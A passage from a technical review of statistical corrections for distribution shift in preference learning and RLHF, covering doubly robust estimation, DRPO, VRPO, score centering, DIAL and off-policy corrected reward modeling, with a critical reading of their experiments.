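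$$166.6 - c\,(1.21 - 1) = 117.0, \qquad c = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_\mu(wf,\,w)}{\mathrm{Var}_\mu(w)} \approx 236.$$

Self-normalization would give 138 words. The correction removes the whole error here because the additional long answer replaced a short one. If the sample had the wrong number of medium answers, some error would remain. In general, the best $c$ leaves a fraction $1-\rho^2$ of the variance, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two quantities. In the toy case $\rho^2$ is 0.95, so the variance falls by a factor of 19.

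Reinforcement learning already uses this idea when it subtracts a baseline $b$ from every reward. With exact weights, this changes only the variance. Han and Hu give the best constant:

$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[R\,w^2\,\|\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\|^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[w^2\,\|\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\|^2\big]}.$$

This is an average reward in which the completions with the largest weighted gradients count most. They note that gradients grow with length and that length tends to correlate with reward, so the plain group mean may be far from the best choice.

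### Doubly robust estimation

A prediction of the result itself can be a much better control variate. Let $L$ be a number computed from a labelled pair, such as a reward model's loss or a 1 when the model misorders the pair. Let $\hat L$ be a second model's prediction of $L$ from the two completions, without the human label. The doubly robust estimate of the average of $L$ under $\pi$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat L] + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat W_i\,(L_i - \hat L_i),$$

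where $\hat W_i$ is the pair weight that the developer computes. The first term needs new completions from $\pi$ but no new labels. The second uses the old comparisons to correct the prediction.

In the toy case, the reward model under test misorders every medium–long pair and no others. Suppose the second model predicts an 80% error rate on those pairs and zero on the rest. Medium–long pairs make up 30% of the comparisons from $\pi$, so the predicted overall error rate is 24%. They make up 12% of the old data and have a weight of 2.5. The prediction is 0.2 too low on each of them, so the correction adds $0.12\cdot2.5\cdot0.2 = 0.06$, or 6 percentage points, which gives the correct total of 30%. With 100 old comparisons, the standard error is 8.1 percentage points for plain weighting and 1.6 for the estimate that combines the second model's predictions with the weighted correction.

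Now suppose the developer doesn't know $\mu$ and sets every weight to 1. The correction is then 2.4% and the estimate 26.4%, still much closer than the unweighted 12%. The reason is that the expected error is a product:

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(\hat W - W)\,(\bar L - \hat L)\big],$$

where $\bar L$ is the average of $L$ over the labels that people might give to the pair. If the weights are right, the first factor is zero and the prediction can be wrong. If the prediction is right, the weights can be wrong. That is what "doubly robust" means. When both are slightly wrong, the errors multiply. Weights that are 20% too large and predictions that are 10 points too low give an error of only 2 points.

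The bias formula doesn't limit the variance, which still depends on the square of each pair's weight times the square of its residual, $L_i-\hat L_i$. For 63,000 pairs of 500-token completions in the normal model ($V = 10$), the standard error is about 0.59 times the typical residual if the residuals are unrelated to the weights. A predictor that always guesses 50% has residuals of 0.5, which gives a standard error of about 30 percentage points.

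Even a perfect predictor hardly does better when labels are noisy. If people choose the better answer 73% of the time, the typical residual is 0.44 even when the predicted probability is exactly right, and the standard error is 26 points. Much of this variance comes from pairs too rare to appear in most datasets. Without them, the estimate relies on the uncorrected prediction for that part of $\pi$'s output. This may be better than plain weighting, which leaves that part out, but only if the prediction is good.

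Like a reward model, the predictor may be least accurate on the heavily weighted pairs. It also needs separate training data, because a predictor that has memorized the old labels has residuals near zero on them, so the weighted term corrects almost nothing.

### Doubly robust preference optimization

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, apply the estimator to the chance that an answer from $\pi$ beats one from the policy that wrote the data. They write that policy as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is $\mu$ here. With $\hat g(y,y')$ for the predicted chance that $y$ beats $y'$, and $Z=1$ if $y_1$ won, each comparison contributes

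$$\frac12\sum_{a=1}^{2}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat g(y,y_a)\big] + \frac12\big(w(y_1)-w(y_2)\big)\big(Z-\hat g(y_1,y_2)\big).$$

Only one answer in each comparison is supposed to come from $\pi$, so the formula uses the weights of single completions instead of their product. For 63,000 pairs of 500-token completions and a perfect predictor, the same label noise gives a standard error of 1.5 points instead of 26. At 1,000 tokens, however, the standard error rises to 19 points.

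They prove that if both models become accurate fast enough, no well-behaved estimator has a smaller error in large samples. Their theorem assumes that the ratio has a constant upper bound, but in the proof the variance grows with that bound. For a 500-token completion in which each token's ratio is 1.1 or 0.9, the bound is about $5\times10^{20}$. They acknowledge that the variance can remain high when the policies differ substantially.

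To test double robustness, they used movie reviews with simulated preferences, so they could compute the true answer. They replaced the preference predictor with random numbers, or the behaviour policy with a model that had no training on reviews, or both. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the root mean squared errors in percentage points were roughly:

| Models used | 500 comparisons | 3,000 comparisons |
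|---|---|---|
| both correct | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| wrong preference predictor | 16 | 13 |
| wrong behaviour policy | 26 | 9 |
| both wrong | 51 | 21 |

One correct model clearly helps. But with random predictions, the error barely fell between 2,000 and 3,000 comparisons, although in theory it should go to zero. The weights were capped at 100 in that test, and the resulting bias could explain the plateau.

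Doubly robust preference optimization (DRPO) trains a policy to increase this estimate minus a KL penalty. At each update, it samples two or three new answers per prompt for the first term. Xu and colleagues clip the weights to between 0.04 and 2.5 during training, so the correction may depend largely on the predictor if the policy moves far.

GPT-4o-mini preferred summaries of Reddit posts from a 1-billion-parameter model trained with DRPO to those from several DPO variants 57.5% to 98.5% of the time. Against RSO, the rejection method, the rate was 69.5%. In dialogue, the version of DRPO with a Bradley–Terry predictor beat PPO 57% of the time and did about as well as DPO. A version whose predictor doesn't assign each answer a single score did best. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the weighted correction, because DRPO, unlike DPO, also learns from new answers during training,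 which may account for much of its lead over DPO.

### Variance-reduced preference optimization

Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, use a second model without any importance weights. Their method, variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO), first trains an auxiliary model to predict preferences. This model is larger or more flexible than the reward model or policy that the developer wants to train. If $\ell$ is the usual preference loss and $\hat\ell$ is its average over the labels that the auxiliary model predicts, VRPO minimizes

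$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\ell_i-\hat\ell_i\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y_1',\,y_2'\sim\mu}\big[\hat\ell(y_1',y_2')\big].$$

The last term comes from new pairs generated by the behaviour policy and labelled by the auxiliary model. If the developer knows $\mu$, the two $\hat\ell$ terms cancel on average, whatever the auxiliary model predicts. These terms reduce the variance because the predicted loss on the old pairs shows whether the dataset happens to contain unusual pairs.

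The loss remains correct for $\mu$, so VRPO doesn't correct a shift to a new policy. To correct the shift, a developer would have to sample the new pairs from $\pi$ and multiply each bracket by its pair weight. That gives the doubly robust loss and its variance problem.

Ye and colleagues prove that the variance of the fitted parameters falls by

$$\frac1n A^{-1}HA^{-1},$$

plus two error terms. $A$ measures the curvature of the loss, and $H$ is never negative. One error term shrinks faster than $1/n$. The other is proportional to $1/n$ times the squared error of the auxiliary model, so a poor auxiliary model could cancel the gain however large the dataset is.

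The gain is zero if $\mu$ always generates the same pair, or if the model in training can represent human preferences exactly. In the second case, the expected gradient at the best parameters is zero for every pair, so it doesn't matter which pairs the dataset contains. Only label noise remains, which more unlabelled completions can't reduce. Distribution shift is also harmless in large samples when the model can represent preferences exactly, so VRPO helps when the choice of completions matters.

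In the movie-review task, policies reached an average reward of about 0.95 when the auxiliary model and the behaviour policy were both correct, 0.8 to 0.95 when one was, and less than 0.8 when neither was. The oracle value was 1. On a public dialogue dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, a GPT judge preferred VRPO's answers to DPO's 78% to 81% of the time, depending on the sampling temperature. The closest competitor was a DPO variant for noisy labels, which VRPO beat 53% of the time at temperature 1 and 64% at temperature 0.

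VRPO used a hinge loss here, which ignores pairs the model already orders correctly by a wide enough margin. VRPO beat hinge-loss DPO at least 81% of the time, and ordinary DPO also beat hinge-loss DPO, so the choice of loss doesn't explain the gain. Ye and colleagues attribute the gain to variance reduction. But their behaviour policy was a model fitted to the dataset, so the two added terms cancelled only approximately. Some of the gain could come from training on new answers with labels from a more flexible model. On Reddit summaries, where the available behaviour policy was a poorer match, VRPO still beat DPO but by less.

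### Score centering

Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, replace the multiplication by a ratio with a subtraction. The *score* of a token is the gradient of its log probability under $\pi$. After a given prefix, let $s_v$ be the score of token $v$ and $\bar s = \sum_v\mu(v)\,s_v$ the average score under the policy that samples the tokens. The expected update splits into two parts:

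$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[R\,s] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\mu[R]\;\bar s}_{\text{drift}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}_\mu(R,\,s)}_{\text{signal}}.$$

If $\pi$ and $\mu$ agree, $\bar s$ is zero and only the signal remains. Otherwise, the drift pushes $\pi$ towards $\mu$ after promising prefixes and away from $\mu$ after unpromising ones, whether or not the next token affects the reward.

Suppose $\mu$ samples each of two tokens half the time and $\pi$ samples the first with probability 55%. For a parameter that raises the first token's log-odds, the scores are 0.45 and −0.55, which average −0.05 under $\mu$. Even if every answer gets a reward of 1, training lowers the first token's probability. Score centering removes this drift by subtracting the average, which changes the scores to 0.5 and −0.5 and makes the average update zero. Weighting by exact token ratios also removes it, giving 0.495 and −0.495,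 but truncating large ratios brings some of it back. The centering term depends only on the prefix, so it adds no variance from rare tokens.

Marek and Ryabinin point out that this is a bias correction, but it is incomplete. The signal is still a covariance over tokens sampled from $\mu$, so centering doesn't make old completions representative of $\pi$.

The exact correction needs $\mu$'s probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position. For 1,024 answers of 32,000 tokens each, storing those values would take about 20 terabytes. Marek and Ryabinin instead save the 128 largest log probabilities at each position and fill in the rest from $\pi$, rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to 1. Saving either 128 or 32 values worked as well as the exact version in their tests, and total running time stayed within 1% of the other methods'.

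They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on maths problems while rounding the sampler's numbers more and more coarsely. With 8-bit floating point, training was stable even without a correction. When they also stored the sampler's attention cache (intermediate results reused for later tokens) in 4-bit floating point, uncorrected training collapsed within 200 steps, while score centering reached 52% training accuracy and truncated token ratios reached 51%. In the harshest setting, with 8-bit and 4-bit integers, score centering reached 30%, truncated ratios 12% and every other method less than 5%.

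Outdated samples gave a different result. One experiment used a number puzzle and a 0.6-billion-parameter model, with the sampler updated only every 64 steps. The best methods combined centering with truncated or masked ratios and outperformed centering alone. This fits the theory, since the ratios partly correct which tokens the signal comes from. The mismatches were deliberately severe and the answers were short, so the results may not carry over to long runs with milder mismatches.

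Marek and Ryabinin tested score centering only in reinforcement learning, not on preference losses. Centering the score of a whole completion would not change the DPO gradient, because the gradient multiplies the winner's and the loser's scores by equal and opposite factors, and the subtracted average cancels. Han and Hu prove a similar result for rewards centered on the group mean, and add that averaging the score over all possible completions would take too much computation. Centering each token's score would change the DPO gradient, because the winner and the loser have different prefixes.

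This probably wouldn't help with a fixed dataset. The drift is dangerous in reinforcement learning because the sampler is repeatedly replaced by a slightly distorted copy of the trained model, so the error compounds. The policy that generated an old preference dataset never changes. In Marek and Ryabinin's offline test, training failed when some rewards were negative, which they treat as a separate problem and don't study further. DPO is closer to that case because it lowers the probability of the losing answers in a fixed dataset.

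### Density ratios over features

Much of the variance in a completion's weight comes from wording that people don't care about. A developer could instead summarize each completion by a few features $\phi(y)$, such as its length, its format and whether it contains a mistake, and compare how often the two policies produce those features:

$$w_\phi = \frac{\pi(\phi(y)\mid x)}{\mu(\phi(y)\mid x)} = \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[w \mid \phi(y)\big].$$

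The second equality holds because adding up the probabilities of all completions with the same features averages their weights. Averaging removes the variation within each group, so

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2] = \mathbb{E}_\mu[w_\phi^2] + \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\mathrm{Var}_\mu(w\mid\phi(y))\big].$$

The last term is never negative, so the feature ratio can't have a higher variance than the full ratio.

Half of the old cat answers contain a blunder that the new model makes 1,000 times less often. If the answers have 500 tokens and their wording otherwise differs as in the normal model with $s = 0.1$, independently of the blunders, then by the variance formula 63,000 pairs weighted over the full text are worth less than one unweighted pair. If the only feature is whether an answer contains a blunder, the weights are 0.001 for answers with a blunder and 1.999 for those without, and the same pairs are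 worth about 15,800 unweighted pairs.

These weights give the right loss only if the features keep everything relevant to the preference. Given the features of two answers, the chance that people prefer the first must not depend on which policy wrote them. The reward model's scores must also depend only on those features, or at least have the same distribution given the features and the label, whichever policy wrote the answers. If length were the only feature and both models wrote answers of the same length, every weight would be 1, so the blunders would go uncorrected.

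A developer can estimate this ratio with a classifier, as for full texts, but using only the features as input. Learned features, such as a language model's internal representation of a text (its *embedding*), may capture qualities that nobody thought to list. But an embedding with thousands of dimensions can also reveal which model wrote the text, which brings back the extreme weights. Using fewer features lowers the variance but raises the chance of omitting something relevant.

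### Domain-invariant reward models

Wu and Choudhury change the features until old and new texts look alike, rather than weighting the old comparisons. Their method, DIAL (Domain Invariant Alignment for Language), needs labelled pairs from a source domain and unlabelled texts from a target domain. For an old preference dataset, the unlabelled texts could be new completions from $\pi$.

DIAL puts two output heads on one language model. The reward head learns from the labelled pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. The critic head is trained to score source texts higher than target texts, with a penalty that keeps its output from changing too steeply. The largest achievable gap between the average source and target scores estimates the Wasserstein distance, the minimum cost of moving one distribution onto the other. Training also adjusts the language model's embeddings to shrink this gap while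 keeping them useful for predicting reward. Unlike a likelihood ratio, the Wasserstein distance remains finite when the source and target texts don't overlap.

Wu and Choudhury prove a bound on the reward model's error in the target domain,

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} \le \epsilon_{\text{source}} + \tfrac12 K\,W_1,$$

where $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance and $K$ limits how fast the reward can change. They state it for distributions of prompts and responses, which training can't alter. Applying it to the embeddings requires that texts with the same embedding deserve the same judgement. Otherwise the distance could be zero because good old answers coincide with bad new ones.

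They tested DIAL with a 2-billion-parameter model. The first three rows below show accuracy on held-out comparisons, and the last shows the rank correlation with essay scores:

| Transfer | Source labels only | DIAL | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English forum posts to three other languages | 62.1% | 66.1% | 65.9% |
| Formal rewrites to original forum posts | 67.1% | 70.3% | 72.7% |
| 10 labelled safety comparisons to the full dataset | 84.5% | 92.0% | 100% |
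| Short arguments to long student essays | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

DIAL did as well as training on target labels in the language test, but much worse than it on essays. There, adding a loss for imitating the preferred source texts did equally well, with a correlation of 0.56.

The first three tests suit the method because good and bad answers should be about equally common in both domains. Translating or rewriting a post changes its wording more than its quality, and the ten safety comparisons came from the target dataset. A new policy can change how common good and bad answers are. If half of the old cat answers contain a blunder and almost none of the new ones do, embeddings that encode blunders will differ between the two sets. DIAL's critic then pushes the language model to remove information about blunders from its embeddings, while the reward loss pushes it to keep that information. Feature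 weights avoid this conflict because they change how much each old comparison counts without changing the features.

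## Reweighting the training of a reward model

DIAL avoids completion weights by changing a reward model's features. Ackermann and colleagues instead use completion weights to retrain the reward model as the policy changes, without new labels, in a method called Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling (OCRM). Its theory requires exact pair weights, but in the language-model experiments they raised the weights to the power 0.001, which made them nearly equal. The resulting policies were clearly better than those from ordinary training, but the weights probably contributed little to the improvement.

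### The inconsistency argument

Write $\mathcal{L}_\pi(\theta)$ for the average Bradley–Terry loss of a reward model with parameters $\theta$ on comparisons between completions from $\pi$. As the old dataset grows, ordinary training approaches the parameters $\theta_\mu$ that are best for the behaviour policy. The developer needs the parameters $\theta_\pi$ that are best for the current policy:

$$\theta_\mu = \arg\min_\theta \mathcal{L}_\mu(\theta), \qquad \theta_\pi = \arg\min_\theta \mathcal{L}_\pi(\theta), \qquad \mathcal{L}_\pi(\theta_\mu) \ge \mathcal{L}_\pi(\theta_\pi).$$

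The inequality holds by definition, and more comparisons from $\mu$ don't remove the gap. The reward model is therefore an *inconsistent* estimator, meaning that it doesn't converge to the intended value however much data it gets. The policy gradient uses the reward model's scores, so it is generally inconsistent too. With exact weights, the weighted loss on the old pairs equals $\mathcal{L}_\pi$ in expectation, and its minimizer converges to $\theta_\pi$ as the dataset grows.

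Each policy update changes $\theta_\pi$, so in principle the developer has to retrain the reward model after every update. $\theta_\pi$ is also only the closest approximation to human preferences on $\pi$'s completions, and Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that using it doesn't guarantee convergence to the best policy.

### An error bound that grows with the largest weight

For a finite dataset of $N$ pairs, they prove a bound on how much worse the weighted reward model is than the best one. Suppose that no pair's loss exceeds $C$ and no pair weight exceeds $W_{\max}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the excess loss on $\pi$'s pairs is at most

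$$4\,W_{\max}\,\mathfrak{R}_N + W_{\max}\,C\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\log\frac{2}{\delta}}.$$

Here $\mathfrak{R}_N$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the candidate reward models can match random plus and minus signs on $N$ pairs. Both it and the second term shrink as $N$ grows, so the weighted reward model is consistent. Without weights or distribution shift, the same bound holds with $W_{\max} = 1$.

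With the 278,496 pairs used in the experiments and $\delta = 0.05$, the second term is about $0.005\,W_{\max}\,C$. Once $W_{\max}$ passes 194, this term alone exceeds the largest possible loss, and the bound guarantees nothing. If every token ratio is 1.1 or 0.9, the pair weight can reach about 600 million for two completions of 106 tokens, the maximum length in the chatbot experiments.

Flattening makes $W_{\max}$ small, but the theorem then bounds the loss on the compromise distribution $Q$, not on $\pi$. The proof also treats the weights as fixed in advance, but in OCRM they depend on the data, because the policy in the numerator was trained against a reward model fitted to the same comparisons.

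### The training loop

Retraining the reward model after every update would cost too much, so Ackermann and colleagues do it once per round:

1. Fine-tune a pretrained model on reference answers. The result is the SFT policy, which serves as $\mu$.
2. Sample pairs of completions from $\mu$ and label them.
3. Train a reward model on all the pairs, multiplying each loss by the pair weight for the current policy. In the first round the current policy is $\mu$, so every weight is 1.
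4. Train the policy against this reward model with PPO for 100,000 completions. The KL penalty measures distance from the policy at the start of the round, not from $\mu$.
5. Reset the optimizer and PPO's value network, which predicts the expected reward, and return to step 3.

The KL reference moves because the new reward model should be accurate near the current policy, so the penalty should keep training close to that policy. The denominator of the weight remains $\mu$ in every round because the dataset never changes, so the distance the weights have to correct keeps growing.

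The final policy was much worse with 10,000 completions per round than with 100,000, although shorter rounds should work better in theory. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that this is because the value network needs about 20,000 completions after each reset before it predicts well.

### Win rates and running times

The experiments follow the gold-model set-up. An 8-billion-parameter reward model labelled the training pairs and judged the final policies by comparing their outputs with the reference answers in the dataset. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and answering short chatbot requests. For summarization, the plain PPO policies were trained on 300,000 completions, the same number that OCRM uses in three rounds.

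| Task and model | PPO | OCRM, two rounds | OCRM, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three runs, each with its own SFT model and dataset. The standard deviations are 2.7 points for PPO, 2.9 for two rounds and 1.7 for three, so the gain of almost 11 points is unlikely to be due to chance. Every other row reports a single run. In the 6.9-billion-parameter row, GRPO replaces PPO in both methods, and the reward model has only 1 billion parameters.

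The 28-point gain for Pythia 2.8B is probably due largely to a bad baseline run. PPO did worse with that model than with the smaller Pythia model, and worse than DPO, which reached 64.8%. The gains on chatbot requests are small. For Qwen, DPO reached 67.6%, within two points of OCRM.

To check that the results didn't depend on the gold model, Ackermann and colleagues repeated the summarization experiment with GPT-4.1 nano as both labeller and judge. PPO won 57.0% of comparisons, two rounds of OCRM 62.9% and three rounds 70.4%. In a longer run with the gold model, a fourth round raised the win rate from 71.7% to 74.4%, and a fifth to 74.9%. The policies' answers also became slightly less varied. When a Qwen model answered the same chatbot request 20 times, its answers had 11.9 different meanings on average after PPO and 11.3 after three rounds of OCRM.

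OCRM requires modestly more computation than PPO. On eight A100 graphics processors, PPO took 549 minutes, including 42 for the reward model. Three rounds of OCRM took 653 minutes, 19% longer. For each additional reward model, computing the weights took 10 minutes and training took 42. Two rounds would take 432 minutes, less than the full PPO run.

### Retraining on the policy's own completions

Another way to update the reward model is to train it on samples from the current policy. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2024) does this without new human labels. Its method, RLP, trains a reward model and a policy in the usual way, retrains the reward model on samples from that policy, and then retrains the policy. One version uses the samples without any labels to learn a better representation of them. The other, RLP-SPG, generates synthetic preferences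 for them.

Ackermann and colleagues used RLP-SPG as a baseline, writing their own version because they found no public code. Their version samples ten completions per prompt and uses another model to group those with the same meaning. If the largest group has at least four members, it takes a winner from that group and a loser from a different one. The completions come from the right policy, but the labels rest on the assumption that the policy's most common answer is its best.

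That assumption worked poorly here. On summaries with Pythia 1B, RLP-SPG reached 57.1%, with a standard deviation of 9.7 points over three runs, while PPO reached 62.9%. With Qwen, RLP-SPG reached 72.8% and PPO 80.5%. On chatbot requests, RLP-SPG beat PPO by 2.3 points with Pythia but lost by 5.3 with Qwen. These results are weak evidence about RLP itself, because the developers of a rival method reimplemented it. But there is also reason to expect poor results on summaries, because if a policy has learned to leave out the same important detail most of the time, the largest group of summaries will share the omission.

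Wu and Choudhury also adapted a reward model during PPO, using DIAL to make its features for the old and current completions more similar. They report faster training and better results on held-out safety prompts than with a fixed reward model. DIAL doesn't generate labels, so it avoids the problem with RLP-SPG.

### What the weights contributed

In their main language-model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues combined the relative ratio ($\alpha = 0.9$) with flattening ($\eta = 0.001$). A pair with exact weight $W$ then gets the weight

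$$\left(\frac{W}{0.9 + 0.1\,W}\right)^{0.001}.$$

The fraction can't exceed 10, so the final weight can't exceed $10^{0.001}$, or 1.0023. The weight falls as low as 0.9 only if the old policy is more than $10^{45}$ times as likely as the new one to write the pair.

The policies in these experiments moved tens of nats away from $\mu$. Under the normal model, at 40 nats per completion, the log of the pair weight has a variance of 160 and a standard deviation of 12.6. Multiplying the log weight by 0.001 reduces the standard deviation to 0.013, so the weights of typical pairs differ by about 1%. This figure is inferred from the normal model rather than measured. The true spread could be larger, because a heavily trained policy may give some old completions extremely low probabilities. But even a standard deviation of 100 nats before scaling would produce differences of about 10%.

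If the weights caused the gain, increasing the exponent should change the result in a consistent direction. Ackermann and colleagues tried four exponents on summaries, using two rounds, a slightly different version of Pythia 1B, and no relative ratio. The middle columns below are again inferences for a divergence of 40 nats.

| $\eta$ | Share of the shift corrected | Typical difference between weights | Win rate |
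|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 1.3% | 74.3% |
| 0.003 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 70.0% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 13% | 74.3% |
| 0.03 | 3% | 46% | 72.2% |

Plain PPO reached 64.4%. Increasing the exponent thirtyfold produced no trend, and the differences between rows are about as large as random variation between runs would produce. Ackermann and colleagues conclude that the exponent has a noticeable effect, but that every value they tested improves on PPO. Every value would also improve on PPO if the gain came from other parts of the method.

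Much larger exponents wouldn't have been practical either. At 40 nats, the largest exponent that keeps half of the effective sample size is about 0.066, which corrects 6.6% of the shift.

Ackermann and colleagues defend the choice of 0.001 on the grounds that completions in the chatbot experiments have 106 tokens, so the flattened weight is approximately the geometric mean of the token ratios. But the geometric mean over 106 tokens requires an exponent of 1/106, or 0.0094, which is more than nine times as large. Over both completions in a pair, it requires 1/212, or 0.0047. An exponent of 0.001 would give the geometric mean for a text of 1,000 tokens. Their argument fits $\eta = 0.01$ much better, and that exponent gave the same win rate as 0.001 in the summarization test.

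#### The moved KL reference

OCRM changes several things at once, and Ackermann and colleagues tested some of them separately in single runs on summaries with Pythia 1B:

| Training | Win rate | Average gold score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% | −8.62 |
| PPO with resets of the value network and optimizer | 60.0% | −8.41 |
| PPO with a moved KL reference | 67.5% | −7.71 |
| OCRM, two rounds | 68.6% | −7.56 |
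| OCRM, three rounds | 71.7% | −7.28 |

The run with a moved KL reference kept the original reward model throughout and gained 7.9 points over PPO. The full method gained 9.0 points with two rounds and 12.1 with three. The resets, the retraining, the weights and chance together account for the difference of 1.1 to 4.2 points.

These ablations don't include a reward model retrained with equal weights, which is the comparison that would isolate the weighting. Retraining could help by itself. If each round reached its optimum, the policy after round $i$ would be proportional to $\pi_i\,e^{R_i/\beta}$, where $\pi_i$ is the policy at the start of the round and $R_i$ is that round's reward model. Multiplying out $m$ rounds gives

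$$\pi_{m+1} \;\propto\; \mu\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_m}{\beta}\Big).$$

This is the policy that a developer would get by averaging the $m$ reward models and using a KL penalty of $\beta/m$. Two reward models trained on the same pairs still make somewhat different mistakes if their training order or starting values differ, and averaging the models cancels some of these mistakes. Ackermann and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which such ensembles improved the trained policy. OCRM may therefore work partly as an ensemble, regardless of the weights.

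#### Moving the reference without any weights

Later experiments strengthen the case for the KL reference. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) studied this change by itself in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calling it *reference resets*. They used one unweighted reward model, with the same gold model and number of summary pairs, and tuned the KL penalty separately for each method.

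| Model | GRPO | GRPO with reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

With Pythia 1B, the unweighted method ended above OCRM's 73.6%. The comparison isn't exact, because the training algorithms differ and the reference resets used more gradient steps and a tuned penalty. The result still shows that a policy can improve this much without any change to the reward model.

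Neither a weaker KL penalty nor a gradually falling one matched the resets, even though, with a single reward model, the formula above reduces to the optimum for a penalty of $\beta/m$ relative to $\mu$. Ackermann and colleagues had already found that PPO with weaker penalties fell short of OCRM. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues conclude that the resets work by changing how training proceeds. After each reset, the reward rises quickly and levels off. Continued training then moves the policy towards a flatter region, where small changes to its parameters hardly affect the reward. The reward model's loss on the policy's own completions falls during this stage because the policy moves to completions that the unchanged reward model scores more accurately.

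They also found that longer rounds generally worked better. Their training algorithm has no value network, so the slow start of a reset value network can't explain their result.

#### Evidence for the weights

Some results favour OCRM's explanation. In the ablation, the full method beat moving the KL reference alone by 1.1 points after two rounds and 4.2 after three. On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, resetting the reference alone didn't improve summaries, while OCRM raised the win rate from 80.5% to 89.6%. Something besides the moved reference may have helped there, but it could as easily be the retraining as the weighting. Each figure also comes from a single run.

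The clearest support comes from a small demonstration that doesn't involve language. The policy chooses a point on a plane, and the true reward is a surface with many bumps. The reward model is a network with only four hidden units, too small to reproduce that surface. Ackermann and colleagues used the exact weights, without flattening them. The first reward model ranked pairs well near the starting policy but badly once the policy had moved, and plain PPO stopped improving. A reweighted model was more accurate near the current policy, and after three rounds the policy was close to optimal. Exact weights are usable here because the policies overlap enough in two dimensions. The theory can therefore work, but this demonstration shows it only under conditions that long completions don't meet.

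A direct test on language would need few resources. A developer could train two reward models at the start of the same round, one with weights and one without, and compare their losses on new pairs from the current policy. In the gold-model set-up, labelling those pairs takes only computation. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues already measure a reward model's loss this way, on 4,096 pairs.

### When a correct weight can matter

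If a reward model can represent people's preferences exactly, weighted and unweighted training approach the same answer as the amount of data grows. Weighting then only makes the estimate noisier, even when the weights are exact.

Statisticians call a model *misspecified* if no choice of parameters is exactly right. Following Shimodaira's 2000 paper, Ackermann and colleagues say that covariate shift does lasting harm only to misspecified models. The toy case with three answers about cats shows why. Suppose people always prefer the medium answer to either of the others and split evenly between the short and the long one. A very crude reward model can only favour longer answers or shorter ones.

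| Rule | Misordered per 100 pairs from $\mu$ | Misordered per 100 pairs from $\pi$ |
|---|---|---|
| Longer is better | 22 | 40 |
| Shorter is better | 40 | 22 |

Training on the old pairs without weights selects "longer is better", and training with exact weights reverses that choice. But a reward model with a separate score for each answer ranks the medium answer first with or without weights.

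Actual reward models fall in between. In the OCRM experiments, networks of 1 to 3 billion parameters imitated a gold model with 8 billion, so they probably couldn't match it everywhere. The labels also didn't follow the Bradley–Terry model, because the completion that the gold model scored higher was always labeled as preferred, however small the difference. An exact copy of the gold model could therefore lower its loss by scaling up all its scores. But it would already rank the completions perfectly, so reweighting the data couldn't improve its ranking.

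A larger reward model should need the correction less, as long as it has enough data on the kinds of completions the new policy generates.

### Why weights can fade during training

Reweighting may also have little lasting effect on large networks, which can often fit every training example. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights influence such networks early in training, but that this influence gradually disappears.

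The Bradley–Terry loss makes the mechanism easy to see. If a reward model orders a pair correctly by a large margin $d$, its loss is about $e^{-d}$. Multiplying by a weight gives

$$W e^{-d} = e^{-(d-\log W)},$$

so weighting the pair by $W$ has about the same effect as reducing its margin by $\log W$. For a weight of 100, that is a reduction of 4.6. If the model can order every pair correctly, it can always lower the loss by scaling up its scores, so the margins keep growing and 4.6 becomes negligible. Earlier theory, which Byrd and Lipton cite, shows that linear classifiers trained this way converge to the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes. That boundary depends on where the examples lie and not on their weights.

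Byrd and Lipton tested whether deep networks behave similarly. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 images, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, weighting dogs more heavily made the network label more images as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, that proportion was no longer clearly related to the class weights. Networks trained with different class weights agreed on 82% of test images, slightly more than the 78% agreement between networks that differed only in their random starting point. The 82% compares majority votes over nine runs, which makes agreement somewhat more likely. Flipping 5% of the training labels didn't restore the effect of the weights, because the network could still memorize all the examples.

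They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to detect whether two sentences mean the same thing. But the most extreme weights took over 100 passes through the training data to lose their influence, and developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four.

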